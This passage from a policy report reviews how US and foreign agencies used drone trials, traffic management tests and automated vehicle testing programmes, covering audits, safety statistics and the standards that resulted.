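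The 2025 audit found that the FAA collected and shared data from its partnership programmes but "is not using comprehensive data to inform rulemaking" (quoted in Unmanned Airspace, *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*). Officials could not combine or trust the data because different offices kept their own records and staff entered data by hand, in several cases filing operators under the wrong programme. For one operator, the FAA and the lead participant had different flight totals.

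The auditors also found that the FAA's data listed one operator's BVLOS flights as having a visual observer, though the operator told them it had flown without one. The figure of 763 comes from the same data, so it may be too low. Corrections seem unlikely to change the overall picture, because participants described flight without observers as a problem they had not solved. But an agency needs to know which flights had observers if it wants to write a rule about removing them.

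The audit is strong evidence that the FAA did not pool the results of its trials and derive its proposed BVLOS rule from them. It appeared on 30 June 2025, only weeks before the FAA proposed the rule, when most of the drafting must have been finished. Officials may still have learned a lot from watching the flights and talking to operators, and this could have influenced the draft.

The 2022 audit listed staff turnover and poor coordination between FAA offices among the causes of participants' frustration. Three years later, changes of programme manager had affected all but one of BEYOND's lead participants. A new manager has to learn what a team is trying to do and what the agency has promised, which presumably slows approvals.

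GAO's *FAA Should Improve Its Approach to Integrating Drones* (2023) compared four FAA activities, including both pilot programmes, with six practices for learning lessons from experience. It found that the FAA had no formal process for learning such lessons and no comprehensive drone strategy. The agency's planning documents listed activities but not the goals they served, which makes it hard to decide what a trial should measure.

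Participants in the first programme engaged with more than 12,800 people, and the FAA's final report described evidence on social and economic effects as important for rulemaking. BEYOND was supposed to continue this work, but the FAA stopped collecting data on benefits after its rulemaking team decided it no longer needed them. The agency also stopped collecting data on community engagement. The auditors objected that the FAA could not know how far affected communities accepted BVLOS flights.

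The rulemaking team's decision to drop the subject is understandable, because some of the evidence was poor. The Reno team estimated that drones carrying defibrillators could raise survival from cardiac arrest from 10% to 40%, but the figure came from Flirtey, a drone delivery company. Virginia Tech surveyed residents of Christiansburg, Virginia, a year after Wing began deliveries there, and 87% liked the idea of drone delivery. The FAA suggests in its summary that experience of the service may improve opinion. That could be right, but the comparison was with surveys of the general population, and Christiansburg may have been friendlier to drones from the start. A survey before the service began would have helped to show whether opinion had changed. By dropping the subject, the agency gave up the chance to collect better evidence on something local governments were especially well placed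 to study.

**Unclear research needs and unreliable funding.** In its 2024 law, Congress ordered a further study of the FAA's research partnerships. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit under contract to the FAA, wrote the resulting report, *FAA UAS and AAM Integration* (2025). It credited the partnerships with substantial progress but found that partners often lacked a clear idea of what the FAA would need to know in future. The panel recommended that the agency identify its long-term data needs and publish a research plan for the next three years.

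Partners in different programmes also had trouble sharing data. The panel wanted new agreements to remove the contractual barriers, deal with liability and explain how the FAA would use the results in rules or standards. Companies have a legitimate reason to protect commercial information, so the panel proposed requiring or encouraging data sharing only where contracts allowed it. The panel also noticed that applications for waivers and exemptions contain plenty of information about the technology that companies are developing. The FAA considered this information but did not analyse it systematically.

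The panel recommended that the FAA ask Congress for baseline funding for BEYOND so that public bodies could afford to take part. Lee County had left the first programme over money seven years earlier. A local government without a budget for trials depends on its commercial partners to pay for them, and those partners will prefer flights that help their business. This may be one reason why the trials produced many deliveries but little comparable data, though none of the reviews tested that explanation.

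### The promised fixes and BEYOND's second phase

The FAA agreed with all six recommendations in the 2022 audit, all four from GAO and all seven in the 2025 audit, but it has not always acted on them quickly. GAO asked the FAA for a comprehensive drone strategy in January 2023 and still listed that recommendation as open after contacting the agency in March 2026. By 2025, however, one division of the FAA's drone office had a process for learning lessons, which the Academy's panel wanted the agency to use more widely.

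In response to the 2025 audit, the FAA said it had begun planning to carry out every recommendation by 31 May 2026. It was also acquiring software to transfer operators' data automatically, according to Unmanned Airspace. The auditors had asked for, among other things:

- new performance indicators for BEYOND
- a way to add and replace lead participants
- a single searchable database of BVLOS flights from every FAA office and programme
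- a better process for checking the data
- an explanation to participants of how the FAA uses their data in making policy
- a policy on the use of social and economic benefit data, and a new effort to engage communities

The FAA has acted publicly on the first two. BEYOND's second phase began in 2025 with the existing participants, under the 2024 law, and runs until 2029. On 27 August 2026 the agency announced that it would select up to eight more governments, which could double the programme's size, as AASHTO Journal's *FAA Begins Phase 2 of ‘BEYOND’ Drone Testing Program* reported. The FAA has also changed the performance measures, according to Daleo. New participants should make the results more varied if they fly, but in the first phase two of the eight participants accounted for nearly all the BVLOS flights.

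More participants will also produce more records, so the shared database will matter more. Without it, the FAA could have the same difficulty as before, but with twice as many teams.

The new trials will cover operations at airports, in controlled airspace and across national borders, as well as public safety and gaps in rural infrastructure. The FAA may favour proposals for larger drones, longer distances and higher altitudes, according to avi-go's summary of a note by the law firm DLA Piper. The trials cannot influence the first BVLOS rule, because the final version had been at the White House for nearly seven weeks when the FAA announced the expansion. Their results could inform later amendments, and would be most useful if the FAA told participants now which amendments it has in mind.

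## Test sites and trials for drone traffic management

BEYOND's participants said they still used visual observers partly because they lacked drone traffic management services. NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, had begun developing the concept for such services in 2013 and later tested it with the FAA and dozens of companies. It expected millions of small drones, most of them flying below 400 feet, where air traffic controllers do not manage them. NASA proposed that private companies, rather than controllers, coordinate the flights by exchanging data under rules set by the FAA.

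### How the system works

An operator sends a flight plan to a service company, perhaps through a phone app. The plan describes one or more blocks of airspace that the drone will stay inside, each with a start and end time. The company finds out which other companies have flights nearby, gets their plans and checks whether any blocks overlap in both space and time.

If two planned flights overlap, one operator can choose another route or time. The two operators can also agree to share the airspace, but must then keep their drones apart by other means, such as onboard sensors. Most of this happens before take-off. *Strategic Deconfliction Performance* (Rios, Homola and colleagues, 2020) describes resolving overlaps in this way as the first of three layers of protection, followed by keeping aircraft apart in flight and last-moment collision avoidance.

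During the flight, the company compares the drone's position with the plan. In NASA's prototype, a drone that left its block of airspace became "nonconforming". If it stayed outside for 60 seconds or crossed a further buffer, it became "rogue", and the software treated it as a drone that would not return to its plan.

The FAA connects to the companies through a data gateway called the Flight Information Management System. The agency can publish airspace restrictions and request information about flights without directing the traffic itself. Authorities can also reserve a block of airspace at short notice, such as for a rescue helicopter, and the companies then warn their operators.

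Exchanging plans separates only those drones whose operators take part. It does not reveal a crop duster whose pilot files no plan, so drones still need some way to avoid other aircraft.

The FAA already had a simpler service, which relied on private companies to give drone operators nearly instant permission to fly in controlled airspace around airports. By November 2020, 17 companies offered it near 726 airports, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021). This was good evidence that companies could connect reliably to the FAA, but they did not have to coordinate flights with one another.

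### The test sites

The 2012 law that ordered a small-drone rule also led to a network of test sites. The FAA first chose six operators: the University of Alaska Fairbanks, the State of Nevada, Griffiss International Airport in New York, North Dakota's commerce department, Texas A&M University at Corpus Christi, and Virginia Tech. It added New Mexico State University in 2016.

The sites offered different test conditions. Satellite navigation works less well at Alaska's high latitude, for instance, and the Texas range extends over the Gulf of Mexico. New York's site had an indoor operations centre, and Virginia's had a closed road for testing radio links between ground equipment and drones (Aweiss and Jung, 2019, *Flight Demonstration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM)*).

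The sites also did much of the organising. For the last round of trials, NASA gave two sites the same description of the work, and each site wrote test plans and recruited drone makers, operators, service companies, radar suppliers and public safety agencies. Service companies had to pass simulations and other checks before taking part, and partners had to supply data. NASA therefore had more control over what it would learn than the FAA did in its pilot programmes with local governments, where the teams' own missions largely determined the flights.

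### NASA's four rounds

NASA made each round harder than the last:

| Round | Places and dates | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Crows Landing, California, August 2015; six test sites, spring 2016 | Rural flights within the operator's sight |
| 2 | Reno-Stead Airport, Nevada, October 2016; six test sites, May and June 2017 | Flights beyond sight in thinly populated areas |
| 3 | Six test sites, March to May 2018 | Flights beyond sight over suburbs and near airports |
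| 4 | Reno, June 2019; Corpus Christi, August 2019 | Dense city traffic and large-scale failures |

In the first round, NASA's own software coordinated the flights. Operators submitted their plans, and the software checked each one for conflicts and accepted or rejected it, SpaceNews reported. AINonline's *NASA, FAA Test Sites Conduct Largest Drone Management Test* (2016) counted 24 drones in a three-hour test, with 22 in the air at once and dozens more in simulation. NASA's project leader, Parimal Kopardekar, reported no testing problems that day. This is encouraging but not very surprising, because a single central system is easier to run than several that have to coordinate with each other.

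In 2017 NASA added service software from five companies, including Google and Amazon. Operators submitted 1,488 flight plans, and the software accepted more than 90% of them. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) National Campaign II* (Aweiss, Owens and colleagues, 2018) identifies one dataset as best for further study, but it contained only 127 real flights with acceptable data. Many of the other plans lacked position reports or had invalid aircraft data, and the test sites supplied detailed files for only a small share of operations.

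The second round was more useful for finding gaps in the design. The test sites and their partners concluded that service companies had to communicate with each other to resolve conflicts. They also wanted a discovery service to help companies find one another and learn about each other's flights.

Flight crews often had little idea whether or how they were using the traffic management system, because other organisations had written the software and designed the scenarios. They wanted to know more about neighbouring drones than they were willing to share about their own. Some worried about security, and some were unwilling to share position reports during normal flight. This reluctance is an argument for making some sharing compulsory in a system that depends on shared data.

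The third round focused on radio links, navigation, data exchange and ways to detect other aircraft. Aweiss and Jung reported that this round helped NASA find gaps in the data format and in the connections between parts of the system, but they described the gaps only in general terms.

### What failed in the 2019 trials

NASA set 20 numerical measures for the last round, most of them with pass marks, and published detailed results for several. Participants made 352 flights with the help of seven service companies, and simulated drones added to the traffic. Jung, Rios and colleagues (2020) explain in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System Off-Nominal Operations Reporting System* that these flights only imitated flight beyond visual line of sight, because observers kept the drones in view when the operator could not see them. The trials therefore tested the data exchange much more thoroughly than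 flight without observers.

The main measure was how often companies resolved conflicts between flight plans. Rios and colleagues analysed 327 flights and found that 16, all simulated, had an unresolved conflict with another flight, so the companies narrowly met a 95% target. But NASA counted an overlap as resolved if the operators had agreed to it, and 185 of the flights, more than half, had at least one such agreement. Some companies had also taken shortcuts, such as programming their software to accept every request from a simulated drone. The result is good evidence that companies could exchange plans and notice overlaps, but weaker evidence that they could negotiate sensibly or find separate airspace for each drone.

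Surprisingly, the same company managed both flights in seven of the eight pairs that still conflicted. The researchers suspected that some companies checked new plans against their competitors' flights but forgot to check them against their own. This is easy to fix once noticed, and they recommended that future approval tests look for it.

Priority flights caused more trouble. Operators announced 21 of them, and their plans overlapped with those of 64 ordinary flights. Of those 64, 15 still overlapped when the priority flight took off. NASA classed its two measures of priority handling as inconclusive, partly because the busy schedule left operators too little time to react.

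In one case, a drone had permission to enter a newly reserved block of airspace and flew there without updating its plan. A simulated drone already inside the block had to leave, and it could land only by descending through airspace the first drone had claimed. The service software had correctly flagged the first drone as rogue, but its operator had not followed the procedure. NASA blamed some of these mistakes on the limited training it had given participants.

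NASA also tested whether companies would reject false messages, such as a position report for a drone that the sender did not manage. In *UAS Service Supplier Network Performance*, Rios, Smith and colleagues (2020) found that five of the seven companies passed at least 90% of the tests, NASA's minimum. The combined pass rate was 89.7%, so the network as a whole narrowly failed. One company passed every test in Nevada and then failed repeatedly in Texas. Failures tended to affect all six types of false message at once, which suggested a problem with how a company had installed its software rather than a small coding error.

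A single approval test would have missed the failures in Texas. The researchers recommended continual automatic testing and suggested that regulators consider requirements for software updates. One weak company can also compromise the others, because they rely on the data it accepts and passes on.

Messages between companies took 0.19 seconds on average, within the one-second limit. Negotiation messages missed the limit, and one in twenty took longer than about 3.9 seconds. The researchers saw little effect on the flights from these delays. Crashed servers and badly implemented specifications caused more trouble than slow messages.

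Simulation made it possible to test heavy traffic safely, but limited what the test could show. NASA wanted more than ten aircraft, at least three of them real, in an area of 0.2 square nautical miles. Most good runs reached the required density, but in one Reno run that imitated a widespread loss of communications, no more than two real drones were active at once.

NASA's attempt to learn from mishaps was less successful. Participants filed 116 reports of abnormal events, but 71 had no description or too little to analyse. Of the 45 usable reports, 19 concerned losses of the control link that NASA had planned as part of the test. Another five described real losses or interruptions of the link, and six described trouble with ground equipment such as iPads. A reporting requirement produces little useful information if operators can meet it with an almost empty form.

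### The FAA's pilot and its audit

Congress had ordered the FAA to run its own UTM Pilot Program, which overlapped with NASA's later rounds. The first phase ended in August 2019 after tests in Nevada, North Dakota and Virginia. In one Virginia scenario, a delivery drone, an estate agent's camera drone and a hobbyist's drone were flying when a helicopter arrived to search for missing people. The drone operators received a warning and had to decide whether to land or change route.

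Participants told GAO that these tests were "highly staged", with only a few real drones and the great majority of flights simulated. The FAA and NASA also concluded that the next phase needed more realistic scenarios, with several operations at once. That phase took place in New York and Virginia and ended in November 2020. *Five takeaways from the FAA’s UTM Pilot Program 2 (UPP2)* (2020), an account by the service company OneSky in sUAS News, describes seven months of simulations and trials covering dense traffic, support for public safety agencies, and remote identification, which lets people on the ground find out whose drone is overhead.

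Companies liked the general approach but did not know what would come next. GAO interviewed service companies that had taken part, and all but one wanted more information and planning from the FAA. One complained that the agency had given no timeline even for the parts of the system it had to supply itself. A company cannot sensibly invest in a product for a regulated market without knowing when that market will open. GAO recommended that the FAA publish more about its schedule and set performance goals, and the Transportation Department generally agreed.

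In September 2022, almost two years after the pilot ended, the Department of Transportation OIG (2022) published a separate audit of the traffic management work. The inspector general found that the FAA had made initial progress and that participants considered the pilot a success. But the FAA had not set milestones for the policies and processes that companies needed before they could start operating, or decided how to use the pilot's results.

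The auditors wanted the FAA to review the results and decide whether they could inform rules, according to Unmanned Airspace's *OIG report on FAA UTM implementation*. They also asked for milestones, better communication with industry and a written plan for working with other agencies. The FAA agreed with two of the four recommendations and partly with the other two. The auditors accepted this response but kept all four recommendations open until the agency completed the work.

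The audit is strong evidence that the FAA ran the pilot without a clear plan for turning its results into a rule. The results could still have had an effect, because other organisations could use them too.

### From the trials to a technical standard

FAA officials told GAO that industry was responsible for writing the standards for data exchange between service companies. NASA passed some of its work to industry through the standards bodies. ASTM's committee then issued the first version of F3548, a specification for how the companies' systems work together, in 2021.

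F3548 covers the exchange of flight plans, checks for conflicts, monitoring of drones that leave their planned airspace, and temporary airspace restrictions. It relies on a discovery service that records which company has a flight in which area. The companies then fetch the details directly from each other. Before a company can register a new plan, it must prove that it has the latest version of the other plans nearby. This prevents a company with outdated information from claiming airspace that another company has already claimed.

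The partners in NASA's 2017 trials had asked for such a service. Their request is one of the clearer links between a drone trial and a later technical document, although engineers who wanted to connect several companies might have thought of an index without the trials. The link ran through NASA and the companies, so it did not depend on the FAA having a plan for its own pilot.

The FAA later field-tested parts of the emerging standards at sites that again included those in New York and Virginia. The FAA's *UFT Final Report* lists what was tested, including coordination of flight plans as proposed in the standards, stronger security for data exchanges, and authorised queries of past flight data. These queries could let the FAA investigate an incident without keeping its own record of every flight.

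### Shared airspace in North Texas

The FAA does not yet have a rule for these services, so it accepts them one at a time through its Near-Term Approval Process. Unmanned Airspace reports that the agency issued the first letter of acceptance in May 2024. In July it relied on the process when it authorised several companies to fly commercial drones beyond visual line of sight in the same airspace in North Texas.

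The North Texas Operational Evaluation brings together the drone industry and federal agencies around Dallas and Fort Worth. When GAO visited, it met a delivery company and a local law enforcement agency that uses drones. The evaluation is a more realistic test than the earlier trials because the companies are serving customers and have their own reasons to fly at busy times, so a service company can no longer assume that everyone will follow a script.

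The FAA has been slower to collect regular data on the service companies. Its *Supporting Statement A*, a filing in which the agency justifies its demands for information, introduces a monthly report that the FAA expected about ten companies to submit. The agency had not yet collected any of this data when it made the filing.

If an operator's monthly report lists a service company, that company must confirm that it delivered the level of service it promised. This should help the FAA spot unreliable services. But the companies would be reporting on their own performance, and NASA's security tests in 2019 found failures that a company did not always know about. The FAA would learn more if it also ran its own tests.

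### Certification in the United States and Europe

The long-distance drone rule that the FAA proposed in August 2025 would add a Part 146, replacing the interim process with certificates for "automated data service providers". The agency would approve both the company and the services it offers. Operators would need such services to prevent conflicts between drones, though a large operator could become certified and supply its own. The FAA told the inspector general that it expected to use industry consensus standards for certification, which makes F3548 an obvious candidate for a means of compliance.

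If the final rule keeps Part 146, it will give legal force to the division of work that NASA and the FAA tested, in which companies coordinate flights and the FAA supervises them. The trials helped show that this arrangement could work. They provide less support for choosing it over a single public service, because NASA had settled on several competing companies by the second round and did not compare the two designs.

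The Part 146 rule is not yet final, so no company holds a certificate under it. Companies in North Texas therefore operate under the interim approvals, more than seven years after NASA finished its trials.

Certification would also not solve the problem of keeping drones clear of crewed aircraft. The FAA wants new technology that lets drones and other aircraft exchange positions, but GAO found in February 2026 that the FAA had not set clear roles or technical milestones for developing it. The inspector general had made much the same criticism of drone traffic management in 2022. Until that technology exists, drones have to detect other aircraft on their own, which is one reason the proposed right-of-way rules are controversial.

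The European Union wrote its regulation for drone traffic management, which it calls U-space, before such services were common. It adopted Implementing Regulation 2021/664 in April 2021 and applied it from January 2023. Each member state decides where to designate U-space airspace. Drone operators there must use a certified provider for four services: network identification of drones, flight authorisation, and information about airspace restrictions and other traffic.

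The EU had run its own demonstrations before it wrote the regulation, so the difference is partly one of degree. But European companies knew which services they would have to provide and that they would need a certificate, while American companies were still asking the FAA for a timeline. Even with the law in place, the EU still needed detailed technical methods to make it work, and its aviation safety agency turned to F3548, a standard that companies had already tried out, for the exchange of flight authorisations between providers.

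The U-space regulation did not quickly create a market. Two years after it took effect, very few providers had certificates and member states had designated very little U-space airspace. Companies have little reason to pay for certification until governments designate airspace, which governments have little reason to do where nobody wants to fly. In North Texas, delivery companies already wanted to use the same airspace, so the FAA had a practical reason to approve services there before its rule was ready.

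## Test tracks, road trials and simulation for automated vehicles

NASA learned a good deal about drone traffic software from a few hundred flights, because it mainly wanted to know whether companies' systems could exchange plans. Fatal crashes are so rare that a few hundred drives would provide almost no evidence of whether an automated vehicle kills fewer people than human drivers do.

### How many miles would be enough

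Suppose a vehicle has a constant failure rate F per mile, where a failure could be a crash, an injury or a death. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n, which is very close to e^(−Fn) when F is small. To show with confidence C that the true rate is below F, a fleet has to drive so far that a clean record would have had a probability of only 1 − C at rate F. Solving for n gives:

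n = −ln(1 − C) / F

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing −ln(0.05), about 3.0, by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

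That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to estimate its failure rate with some precision, or to show that it was 20% better than human drivers:

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
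| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, after a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is 20% below the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the miles needed for the last comparison. If the death rate for automated vehicles were only 5% lower, a fleet would need to drive 215 billion miles to show it.

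*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the standards body SAE, objected that the models behind the estimates of billions of miles relied on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters little in RAND's 20% example, where the fleet would be involved in dozens of deaths. It matters more for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers. Such a fleet would have few deaths to count and would also need fewer miles to show the difference.

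Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of automated vehicles before sale by test-driving alone. They recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers would share liability.

### What robotaxi mileage shows now

Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has driven about as far as RAND's first example requires. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) put its pace at more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in July. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher US fatality rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, which would lower the requirement to about 224 million miles.

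Passing either number does not prove that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The formula assumes a record without deaths and a constant failure rate, but Waymo's total combines several generations of hardware and software. The company acknowledges that it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes in the cities where it operates.

The evidence on injuries is much better. Waymo calculates that it has had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The second figure implies about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Even with so few crashes, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around three is about nine.

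The choice of benchmark can affect a safety comparison more than chance does. A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of fatal or serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, pointed out that a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case. Professional drivers in New York are also a different comparison group from all drivers in Phoenix or San Francisco.

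*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a more independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), uses federal crash reports but counts only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 76% lower in Phoenix, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

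IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring, though both calculations use Waymo's mileage and crash reports. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, used insurance claims instead. Over 25 million miles, it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

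All this evidence came after the cars were already carrying passengers. It also covers only one company, so a competitor has to build its own record. Waymo, in a sense, has to do the same whenever it changes its software so much that the old miles are a poor guide to the new version. Regulators still needed some way to judge a vehicle before it had a long record.

### Testing scenarios instead of counting miles

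Most miles on the road are uneventful and show little more than that an automated vehicle can follow a lane, so scenario testing concentrates on situations that could go wrong. Engineers usually start with a description in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle on a motorway". They then list the quantities that matter, such as the gap between the cars, their speeds and how sharply the other car moves across, and give each one a realistic range. Finally, they choose exact values and run the test.

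A simulator can run thousands of combinations of test conditions overnight. Engineers then repeat a sample on a test track to check the simulator's results, and use public roads to look for situations that nobody had listed. This approach is meant to solve what *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) calls the "approval trap", in which conventional testing neither scales nor covers the relevant scenarios systematically.

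Much of the difficulty with this method lies in choosing the scenarios. One engineer interviewed for *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2017) thought it "almost impossible to think about all possible traffic scenarios". A pass rate also means little unless the tester knows how often each scenario occurs. A car that fails one cut-in in a thousand might be safe if such cut-ins are rare, but dangerous if they happen every day. Estimating those frequencies takes a lot of traffic data, which is expensive for one company to collect but useful to all of them. This gave governments a good reason to pay for joint work.

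### Public programmes in Germany, Japan and Britain

Germany's PEGASUS project ran from 2016 to 2019 on a budget of roughly €35 million. The federal economics ministry paid about half, and the 17 partners, which included carmakers, suppliers, a testing company and research institutes, paid the rest. The partners studied a system for driving on motorways, and *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) credits them with defining scenario-based test methods for automated driving.

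The partners built a common database of scenarios and published their method, although companies had less reason to share their raw driving data. They also used open file formats for describing roads and traffic, so that one company's scenario could run in another's simulator. Two successor projects began in 2019. VVM extended the methods to city traffic, and SET Level developed simulation platforms for vehicles with higher levels of automation.

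PEGASUS researchers described scenarios at three levels of detail, which they called functional, logical and concrete. All three terms appear in ISO 34501, the vocabulary standard for automated driving tests that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2022. This contribution is modest but traceable. Engineers from different companies need to agree on what a scenario is before they can compare test results.

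Japan's SAKURA project had a larger effect on the standards. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry has funded it since 2018, and the Japan Automobile Research Institute runs it with the country's carmakers. Researchers recorded traffic on Japanese motorways and used the data to set realistic ranges for manoeuvres such as cut-ins. They also modelled a competent and attentive human driver. The automated vehicle should avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided. This gives testers a pass mark without requiring the vehicle to avoid collisions that no driver could.

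The Japanese carmakers' association published the method as a safety evaluation framework. It sorts dangerous scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in perceiving the road, in other traffic or in controlling the vehicle. Japan then led the drafting of ISO 34502, the 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, which sorts them the same way. This link between a publicly funded programme and a technical standard is at least as clear as the one between NASA's trials and ASTM's drone traffic standard.

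Britain spent more of its money on test sites. The government committed £100 million to test beds for connected and automated vehicles and expected industry to match it. The sites ranged from closed tracks at Millbrook and near Nuneaton to instrumented public roads in London, Coventry and Birmingham. An organisation called Zenzic coordinated the sites, and a company could move from a track to public roads without leaving the network.

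The effect of the tracks themselves on any standard is harder to find. The clearest British influence came through a group at WMG, the University of Warwick's manufacturing research centre, which was a partner in the Midlands test bed. Future Transport News' *First International Safety Standard for Fully Automated Driving Systems Has Been Published* recounts that Siddartha Khastgir of WMG wrote PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020. It covers how to describe an automated vehicle's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the vehicle can operate, such as road type, weather and traffic. Khastgir later led ISO 34503, the international standard on the same subject, which ISO published in 2023.

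HVM Catapult's *Foundational ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* lists partners in WMG's international work from a dozen countries, including the United States, Germany, Japan and China, so none of these standards can be credited to one national programme alone. Public money seems to have mattered mainly because it paid people to develop a method in detail before the committee met, and to keep attending its meetings afterwards.

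China led the work on ISO 34505, according to SMM's *China-led international standards about autonomous driving testing scenarios released*. The 2025 standard covers how to turn scenarios into test cases. It specifies what each case must contain, including its objective, inputs, steps and expected results, and how to judge scenarios by frequency, criticality and complexity (ISO, 2025). A developer that reports passing ten thousand tests would have to show how well those tests cover the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

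### When to trust a simulator

Simulation testing helps little if the simulator is inaccurate. The engineers interviewed in 2017 had already asked whether certification could be based on simulation. If a simulated pedestrian reflects radar differently from a real one, a dangerous car could appear safe, and running the test a million times would repeat the same error.

In November 2026 WMG and its partners announced ISO/PAS 34506, the first international standard for deciding whether a simulator is good enough. It sets out a qualification scheme for virtual test environments, with criteria and procedures for assessing them (ISO, 2026). According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme has three levels, covering how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it.

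Assessing use as well as performance is sensible because a simulator that accurately reproduces braking on a dry motorway may be a poor guide to a wet junction at night. Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues describe the research behind the scheme in *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*. They tied their approach to the vehicle's operating conditions and the objective of the test, then checked it against physical tests at the Canadian government's vehicle test centre.

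The scheme applies to open-loop tests, in which the driving software processes a fixed set of inputs, and to closed-loop tests, in which its actions change what happens next. Errors can build up in closed-loop tests. If the simulated brakes are slightly too strong, every later position in the test will be slightly wrong. The draft that ISO (2026) registered in March gave examples ranging from software-only tests to tests with a real vehicle connected to a virtual scene.

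The standard does not validate individual models, such as the model of a lidar sensor, so engineers need other methods for those. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), for example, proposes a way to judge the credibility of simulated rain in tests of a vehicle's perception. The standard also does not evaluate the driving system, so a car could fail every test in a fully qualified simulator.

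The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less consensus than a full standard. It is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. Its influence will probably come through a new UN regulation that requires manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible. The specification gives them a common way to do this but does not replace the regulation's own requirements. Documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs suggest that a UN working group had draft text on the credibility of virtual testing in July 2021, so regulators were asking for something like this well before ISO supplied it.

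Transport Canada, the country's transport ministry, funded the underlying research and co-led the drafting with WMG. The ministry says that traditional test methods could not keep up with the technology, and that it worked with industry experts, research institutions and foreign regulators on new ones. It therefore paid for research on a method it needed, supplied the track to check it and took the result to a standards committee, a kind of plan that the FAA's drone pilot programmes lacked.

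### The American proving grounds

The US Department of Transportation tried to create its own network of test sites. On 19 January 2017, the last full day of the Obama administration, it designated ten of more than 60 applicants as automated vehicle proving grounds. They included a former bomber plant in Michigan, a disused naval weapons station in California, an Army test centre in Maryland and a partnership of Texas universities and cities. The sites were supposed to share safety practices and test results.

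The designation came with no federal money. In October 2018, the department announced in its policy document *Automated Vehicles 3.0* that it no longer recognised the ten sites. It argued that companies were already testing in many places and that the government should not favour particular locations.

That argument has some merit, since federal designation did not make a track any better. But the department gave up the network without replacing its more useful function, which was to get sites to run comparable tests and pool the results. Several of the tracks stayed open and kept their customers. The designation had little lasting effect because it had never specified a common set of tests, a shared database or a standard for the sites to help write.

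Companies also had little reason to insist on it, since they could already test compliant vehicles on public roads in many states and the larger developers had private tracks. The department would have had to offer money, data or some regulatory advantage to make participation worthwhile, but it offered none of these.

### Permits and disengagement reports in California

California had more power over companies because its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required a permit to test automated vehicles on public roads. The DMV began issuing permits for tests with a safety driver in 2014 and allowed driverless tests from 2018. A company needed another permit to deploy its vehicles to the public, and permission from the state's utilities commission to charge fares.

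Companies with a testing permit had to report crashes that caused injury or any property damage. They also had to file an annual report of disengagements, the times when the automated system failed or the safety driver had to take over for safety reasons. The DMV published these reports along with each company's test mileage, and journalists soon used them to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

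The ranking was a poor measure of safety. A company that tested on quiet suburban roads would have fewer disengagements than one that tested in central San Francisco. Companies also differed in which takeovers they judged necessary for safety. A company could improve its published number by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make the test more dangerous.

Disengagement reports may still have helped the DMV follow one company over time, if it kept testing in the same places in the same way. The crash reports proved more useful to outsiders. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) describes Favarò and colleagues' 2017 analysis of the early crash reports. They found that in most crashes another driver had hit the automated vehicle from behind, usually when it was stopped or barely moving. The finding was specific enough for developers to act on, and later studies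 with much more data have confirmed it.

### The federal crash reporting order

In June 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at impact or within the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA had no national data on such crashes before then, and it wanted the reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls.

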